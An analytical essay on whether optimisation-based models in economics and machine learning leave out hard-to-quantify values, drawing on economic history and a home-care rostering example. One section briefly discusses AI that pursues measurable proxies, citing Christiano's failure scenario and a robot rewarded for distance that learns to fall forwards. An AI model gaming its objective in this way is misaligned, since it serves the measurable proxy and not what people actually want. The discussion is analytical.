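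The history gives only limited support to the claim that economists chose models because they could be optimised. It shows that economists admired physics and borrowed a mathematics of maximisation from it. But Drakopoulos notes that Edgeworth didn't regard a lack of precise numerical data as an obstacle to using mathematics. Without numbers to put into a model, Edgeworth could not have used it to compute a best state, so that was probably not why he chose it.

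### The feelings that Jevons left out

Jevons provides better evidence for the second and third claims. He wrote that motives are of the same kind to the extent that people can weigh them against each other, but are "almost incomparable in power and authority". He therefore ranked feelings, and said that economics dealt only with the lowest rank. Palacio-Vera takes the lowest rank to mean physical pleasures and pains, such as those of eating, hunger and tiring work.

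Jevons saw that moral feelings might not fit on a single scale, and openly left them out. Later economists dropped this restriction. In 1932, Lionel Robbins redefined economics as the study of choice when means are scarce, which covers choosing between a friend and a career as well as between bread and beer. This extended the theory to the feelings Jevons had excluded, although nobody had shown that those feelings fitted on the scale.

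The restriction was also hard to apply in practice. Palacio-Vera points out that some goods and some kinds of work bring mental and moral pleasure too. For example, an economist who counted only a carer's wages and physical fatigue would struggle to explain why she stays in the job.

### What Pareto removed

At the start of the 20th century, Pareto replaced quantities of pleasure with a scale of preferences. A client might prefer Ann to Beth and Beth to Cara, and the theory needs only that ranking. John Hicks, Roy Allen and Paul Samuelson developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s. Bruni's 2010 article, which Carissimo and Korecki cite, is about this change and how it affected psychology's place in economics.

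Economists gained a theory that didn't depend on measuring pleasure, at a time when critics were attacking the psychology in economic theory. They could also drop unnecessary assumptions. But a ranking, like the panel's comparisons of visits, leaves out the client's reasons, which an agency needs to improve its service.

Pareto also limited where the theory applied. He wanted economists to study "logical" actions, in which people reason correctly from true beliefs. For Greek sailors, he considered rowing a logical action and making sacrifices to Poseidon for a safe voyage a non-logical one. He assumed that when people repeat an action often enough, trial and error corrects their beliefs. This is plausible for someone who buys bread every week, but much less so for a client who decides once, after a fall, whether to leave her home. According to Palacio-Vera, most of Pareto's followers ignored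 this limit, just as Jevons's successors had ignored his.

Bruni and Sugden argue in *The road not taken* (2007) that today's defenders of rational-choice theory repeat Pareto's arguments and, like him, must say which behaviour the theory covers and justify the assumption that people's preferences are consistent and stable. Experiments on sensation could bear on that assumption when economists treated utility as part of psychology, but a science of choice separate from psychology needs some other justification for it.

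Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, thinks the usual story exaggerates both how psychological the early theory was and how far later economists rejected psychology. Jevons described pleasure and pain more like mechanical forces than conscious reasons, so his theory was less psychological than it looks. Robbins, supposedly an opponent of psychology, relied on introspection to show that people have ordered preferences. Hands thinks economists were always willing to use psychology that suited them, but psychologists often offered a different kind.

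Pareto's move from pleasure to preferences is weak evidence that economists gave up psychology in order to optimise. Maximising pleasure and choosing the top of a preference scale are equally good optimisation problems, so he could have optimised without the change. He had other reasons for it, including a wish to make economics an independent science.

More recent developments fit the claim better. Since the 1970s, psychologists and behavioural economists have documented many ways in which choices depart from the standard theory. Drakopoulos quotes the economist Sheila Dow, who thinks that the demands of mathematical formalism have hindered attempts to change the theory, and that economists could use a richer psychology if they gave up models of constrained optimisation. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) finds a related habit in behavioural economics. Some economists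 treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what a rational agent inside the person would have preferred. They assume this agent is rational without describing its psychology. This lets them keep a function to maximise, even when there is little evidence that the person has one.

### Things that nobody measured

In *The Trouble With Macroeconomics*, Romer (2016) instead accuses macroeconomists of explaining changes in whole economies, such as recessions and inflation, with imaginary forces. In the "real business cycle" model of 1982, recessions happen because of a fall in the part of output that labour and other inputs don't account for. Romer calls this part "phlogiston", after a substance that chemists once wrongly thought was released by burning. Later models added more random forces, which he calls a troll who changes everyone's wages, a gremlin who changes prices, and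 "aether", which changes investors' attitude to risk.

A home-care agency could make the same mistake. Suppose its visits rise by 5% in a year and its staff hours by 3%, and a manager calls the remaining 2% "growth in trust". The model contains a variable called trust, but lighter traffic or shorter visits would also increase it.

The data can't correct this kind of model because of what economists call the identification problem. In a model with seven variables, each one can depend on the other six and on a constant, which gives 49 unknown numbers. The averages of the seven variables give only seven equations, so the modeller must get the other 42 numbers from somewhere else. If people's expectations also affect each variable, there are 98 unknowns, and 91 must come from elsewhere. Romer thinks modellers hide the assumptions behind these numbers in the mathematics, where few readers will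 find them.

Romer's main example is the policy of Paul Volcker, who became head of the US central bank in 1979. The inflation-adjusted interest rate on loans between banks rose from roughly zero to about 5%. Two recessions followed, unemployment reached 10.8%, and inflation fell. Yet in a prominent model fitted to data that included these years, monetary policy accounted for only a small part of the changes in output and inflation. Romer blames deference to admired leaders in the field, whose theories became more important than the facts.

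Carissimo and Korecki describe nearly the opposite fault. They worry that modellers exclude things they can't quantify, whereas the modellers Romer criticises too readily included things nobody had measured. Both faults could come from choosing whatever keeps a model convenient. But Romer's paper doesn't show that a wish to optimise leads modellers to leave out values such as trust, and it isn't an argument against modelling people's decisions. In *Trouble with Macroeconomics, Update*, Romer says he favours models based on what individuals actually do. For example, if economists think recessions resemble traffic jams, they should study how drivers decide when and how to drive.

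Narayana Kocherlakota's reply to Romer, *Thoughts on “The Trouble with Macroeconomics”* (2016), fits the claim better than Romer's paper does. Kocherlakota, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, largely accepts that macroeconomic models lack evidence for their most important assumptions. He rejects the explanation about leaders, because several lines of research flourished without those leaders' support, and sometimes against their opposition. He blames the way economists think about research. They want precise answers, so they prize "machines", meaning models that many researchers can reuse to answer many questions, and they value colleagues who can make those machines more powerful. He would rather encourage the messy work of finding out how people form expectations. He adds that other fields of economics have already moved towards evidence, so the preference for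 machines is not inevitable.

### Topics without a suitable model

In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020), George Akerlof argues that economists reward "hard" work, which is precise, more than "soft" work, and so neglect important topics that are difficult to study precisely.

A small bias towards precision could have a large effect on what gets studied. Suppose a researcher can study either trust in home care, which scores 9 for importance and 4 for precision, or carers' travel costs, which score 4 and 8. If journals weighted both qualities equally, trust would score higher, by 13 to 12. If they counted precision twice, travel costs would score higher, by 20 to 17. Economists could then all study travel costs even if they agreed that trust matters more. Akerlof argues mainly from examples and from how the profession works, which makes this mechanism plausible but doesn't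 show how many topics economists have neglected because of it.

In *Development, Geography, and Economic Theory* (1995), Paul Krugman describes a case in which economists neglected an idea until they could model it. In the 1940s, Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that a poor country might need to build many factories at once. A single shoe factory could fail because its workers wouldn't spend all their wages on shoes, but workers from many factories would buy each other's products. The argument depends on large factories being more efficient than small ones. This efficiency tends to give a few firms power over their markets, and economists in the 1950s had no simple way to model such markets. Krugman thinks this is largely why the idea lost influence. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a formal version of the argument in 1989.

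Krugman compares this to European maps of Africa. Early mapmakers drew the coast badly but used travellers' reports to fill the interior with rivers and towns, some of them real. Later mapmakers wanted better evidence, and as a result some of this knowledge disappeared from maps for a time. They drew the coast accurately but left the interior almost empty until explorers surveyed it.

Krugman's example is good evidence that economists can neglect an idea because they can't model it. But the neglected idea was about factory size, which is easy to measure. Economists couldn't model it because they had trouble describing competition between large firms. Krugman also defends modelling. He thinks the loss was temporary, and that the early writers would have had more influence if they had stated their ideas in a model.

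Momin Malik's *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the choices researchers make before they build a model. They first choose numbers over a qualitative study, then choose a statistical model, then choose to predict outcomes instead of explaining them. Each choice has limitations that later choices inherit. For example, an agency might count clients' complaints, train a program to predict the count, and test it on records not used in training. Even if the predictions are excellent, the agency won't know why clients complain, because it gave up that question when it chose to count and predict complaints. Readers can use Malik's framework to identify what researchers gave up, but not to establish why they made those choices.

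### Whether AI favours goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, while other goals fall behind. A program can learn to persuade voters by trying many messages and measuring which ones work. Helping a voter decide which candidate would be better for them is much harder to learn by trial and error, because nobody can score each attempt.

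Carissimo and Korecki also worry about AI, because developers train neural networks by optimisation. They point to profit and national income as goals that attract people because they are easy to quantify, but acknowledge that some schools of economics reject national income as a guide to policy.

If the claim is about optimisation in general, George Dantzig's simplex method, invented in 1947, is a counterexample. It solves problems in which the objective and the constraints are sums of quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number. The allowed states form a shape with flat sides, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the objective until no neighbouring corner is better. It requires no measurement while it runs, so it works in the same way whether a number in the objective stands for a carer's wages or for a manager's guess about trust.

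Dantzig once used linear programming to plan his own diet. He wanted to feel full, so he had the computer maximise the weight of his food minus the weight of the water in it. The resulting diet included 500 gallons of vinegar a day, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. After he removed vinegar, the diet included 200 stock cubes a day. Dantzig could use feeling full as a goal even though it isn't easy to measure, but the formula he wrote for it produced unusable diets.

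Christiano's narrower claim still holds despite this counterexample, because a program that learns by trial and error needs a score for each of many attempts. Developers can now use reward models to score vaguer goals, so they have less reason to prefer goals that can be counted, but this method favours goals that judges can recognise.

### The case for formal models

When Dantzig presented linear programming to a meeting of economists and statisticians in 1948, Harold Hotelling objected that the world is not linear. John von Neumann replied that Dantzig had stated his axioms, so people should use the method if their problem satisfied them and not otherwise. This is a good defence of the method, but it leaves users responsible for checking whether the method suits their problem, and they may not check if they have no other.

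Gérard Debreu, whose theorems show which rankings a function can represent, defended the use of mathematics in economics in *The Mathematization of Economic Theory* (1991). He argued that economists need to be especially strict about logic because they can seldom test their theories with experiments as secure as those in physics. Mathematics makes a theory's assumptions explicit, so others can find errors and see which assumptions they can weaken. Debreu also reported that in 1940, less than 3% of the refereed pages in the *American Economic Review* contained mathematical expressions, and these were fairly simple. By 1990, nearly 40% contained more elaborate mathematics.

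But Debreu, a leading defender of mathematical economics, accepted part of the critics' case. He wrote that economists' mathematical training influences which questions they choose, and that the economics could become secondary as a result. Akerlof recognised much the same danger.

Dani Rodrik offers a different defence in *Economics Rules* (2015). He sees economics as a collection of models, each isolating one mechanism, and thinks the skill lies in choosing the right one for the case. Every model leaves things out, so an omission isn't a fault in itself. An unrealistic assumption matters only if it is critical, meaning that a more realistic version would substantially change the conclusion. A roster model can safely ignore the colour of carers' cars, and the agency can find out whether it can also ignore carers' relationships with each other.

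Rodrik's defence works best when modellers have several models and switch between them, but an agency that has paid for one scheduling program is likely to use it for every problem.

### Altruism and fairness

The strongest evidence against the claim is that economists have put moral motives into optimisation models. In the 1970s, Gary Becker modelled an altruist as someone whose utility depends on both their own consumption and another person's. Suppose a parent has $100, her selfish son has $20, and she gives him enough to make their amounts equal. She gives him $40, so each has $60. If he first took $10 for himself in a way that cost her $20, she would have $80 and he would have $30, and her gift would leave each with $55. He therefore doesn't take the $10. Becker called this result the "rotten kid theorem". It shows how altruism can affect the behaviour of people who don't share it, which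 would be hard to see without the model.

In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of fairness in which people dislike having less than others and, usually to a smaller extent, having more. According to Drakopoulos, they were motivated by psychological evidence about how people compare themselves with others and respond to losses. Suppose one carer proposes how to divide $100 with another, and neither gets anything if the second carer refuses. If the second carer minds each dollar of disadvantage as much as losing a dollar, an offer of $20 is worth 20 − 60 = −40 to her, so she refuses it. An offer of $40 is worth 40 − 20 = 20, so she accepts. She would accept any offer above a third of the money, whereas a model with purely selfish people predicts that she would accept a single dollar.

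Both models include only the part of the value that can be calculated from money or consumption. In Becker's model, a son who behaves well out of love and one who wants a larger gift can act identically. Fehr and Schmidt's basic model ignores intentions, which affect what people do. Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in 2003 by varying the proposer's alternatives. When the proposer offered 2 units and kept 8, 44% of people refused if the proposer could have chosen an equal split, but only 9% refused the same offer if the alternative had been to keep all 10.

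Economists have modelled intentions too. In 1993, Matthew Rabin built a model in which people's utility depends on what they believe others mean to do. Such models are harder to work with and often allow several outcomes for the same situation. So a wish to optimise doesn't always exclude moral values from economics, but economists tend to model the simplest version of a value first. A model that "includes fairness" may therefore leave out the kind of fairness that matters for a particular decision.

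### A test for a given model

People can start judging a model by checking what it leaves out. Managers at a home-care agency, for example, could ask clients and carers to describe a good week and a bad one before showing them the model, then compare their answers with its features. Early drafts are useful too, because the modeller may have removed something when the program became too slow.

They can then ask the modeller, "Would you put this feature back if the program ran just as fast?" If the answer is yes, the modeller probably left it out to keep the model easy to solve. Otherwise, the modeller may have no data on it or think it doesn't matter. Lack of data is an unlikely reason if the agency had already measured the feature, as it could with carers' ratings of each other. But the reason for an omission doesn't show whether it is harmful, because a feature left out for convenience or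 for lack of data may be decisive or have no effect on the choice.

To find out, the agency should put the feature back and see whether its decision changes. It doesn't need to optimise the harder model, because scoring one finished roster is much easier than finding the best of all possible rosters. Suppose the model scores rosters in units worth one visit each, and ignores whether the carers of neighbouring clients get on. There are ten pairs of such carers. The agency asks the program for its highest-scoring rosters and counts the pairs that get on in each:

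| Roster | Model's score | Pairs who get on | Score if each pair is worth 2 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 500 | 3 | 506 |
| L | 496 | 8 | 512 |
| M | 490 | 9 | 508 |

K has the highest model score, but of these three rosters, L is the best if a pair who get on is worth between 0.8 and 6 visits. The managers can therefore see that they should probably choose L without knowing the exact figure. If each pair is worth 2 visits, a roster's ten pairs can add at most 20 points, so only rosters with a model score above 492 could beat L's total of 512. If the program can list all of these, the managers can find the best roster without solving the hard problem.

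This calculation requires a feature that people can at least count. If the feature is something like whether clients feel at home with their carers, the managers could instead ask how many visits that feeling would have to be worth to change the decision. L provides four fewer visits than K, so they would have to judge whether clients' greater ease is worth more than those four visits. If they can't answer even roughly, or if the answer differs greatly from client to client, the model can't settle the choice.

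Methods that don't optimise can help here. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed that people often "satisfice", meaning they look for an option that is good enough and then stop. An agency could take the first roster that provides 160 visits, has a continuity score of at least 4 and draws no serious objection from a client or carer. The agency wouldn't have to decide how many visits an objection is worth. It may miss a better roster, so the method suits cases where the agency can describe an acceptable result more confidently than the best one.

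Carissimo and Korecki mention evolution as a process that produces good results without a fixed goal. They also discuss Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who argues that pursuing an ambitious objective directly often leads to dead ends. For example, a robot rewarded for distance may learn to fall forwards, because falling takes it further than its first attempts to bend its legs. Stanley and Joel Lehman tried rewarding simulated robots for doing something new instead. In one difficult maze, these robots found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for robots rewarded for getting closer to it. The method still maximises a score for novelty, so it is only a partial alternative to optimisation. A care agency also can't freely try strange rosters, because clients would suffer when they failed, but it could let a few willing teams experiment with small changes.

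At the Dutch home-care organisation Buurtzorg, teams of up to 12 nurses plan their own visits, without a manager to draw up the roster. A nurse who knows that a client is grieving can swap a visit without assigning a number to the client's grief. This arrangement depends on small teams that know their clients, and a team can overlook a client whom nobody likes visiting.

Qualitative study can reveal features that nobody thought to list. A researcher who spends a morning with a client may notice that she hides her post when one carer arrives. Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but even one may show that the list of features is incomplete. In deliberation, clients, carers and relatives discuss a roster together, so they can hear each other's reasons and change their minds. A daughter who wants her mother to see the same carer every day may accept two carers after learning that a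 single carer would never have a full week off.

Confident speakers can dominate such meetings, and a client who is afraid of her carer is unlikely to say so in front of him, so the agency still needs to ask her in private.
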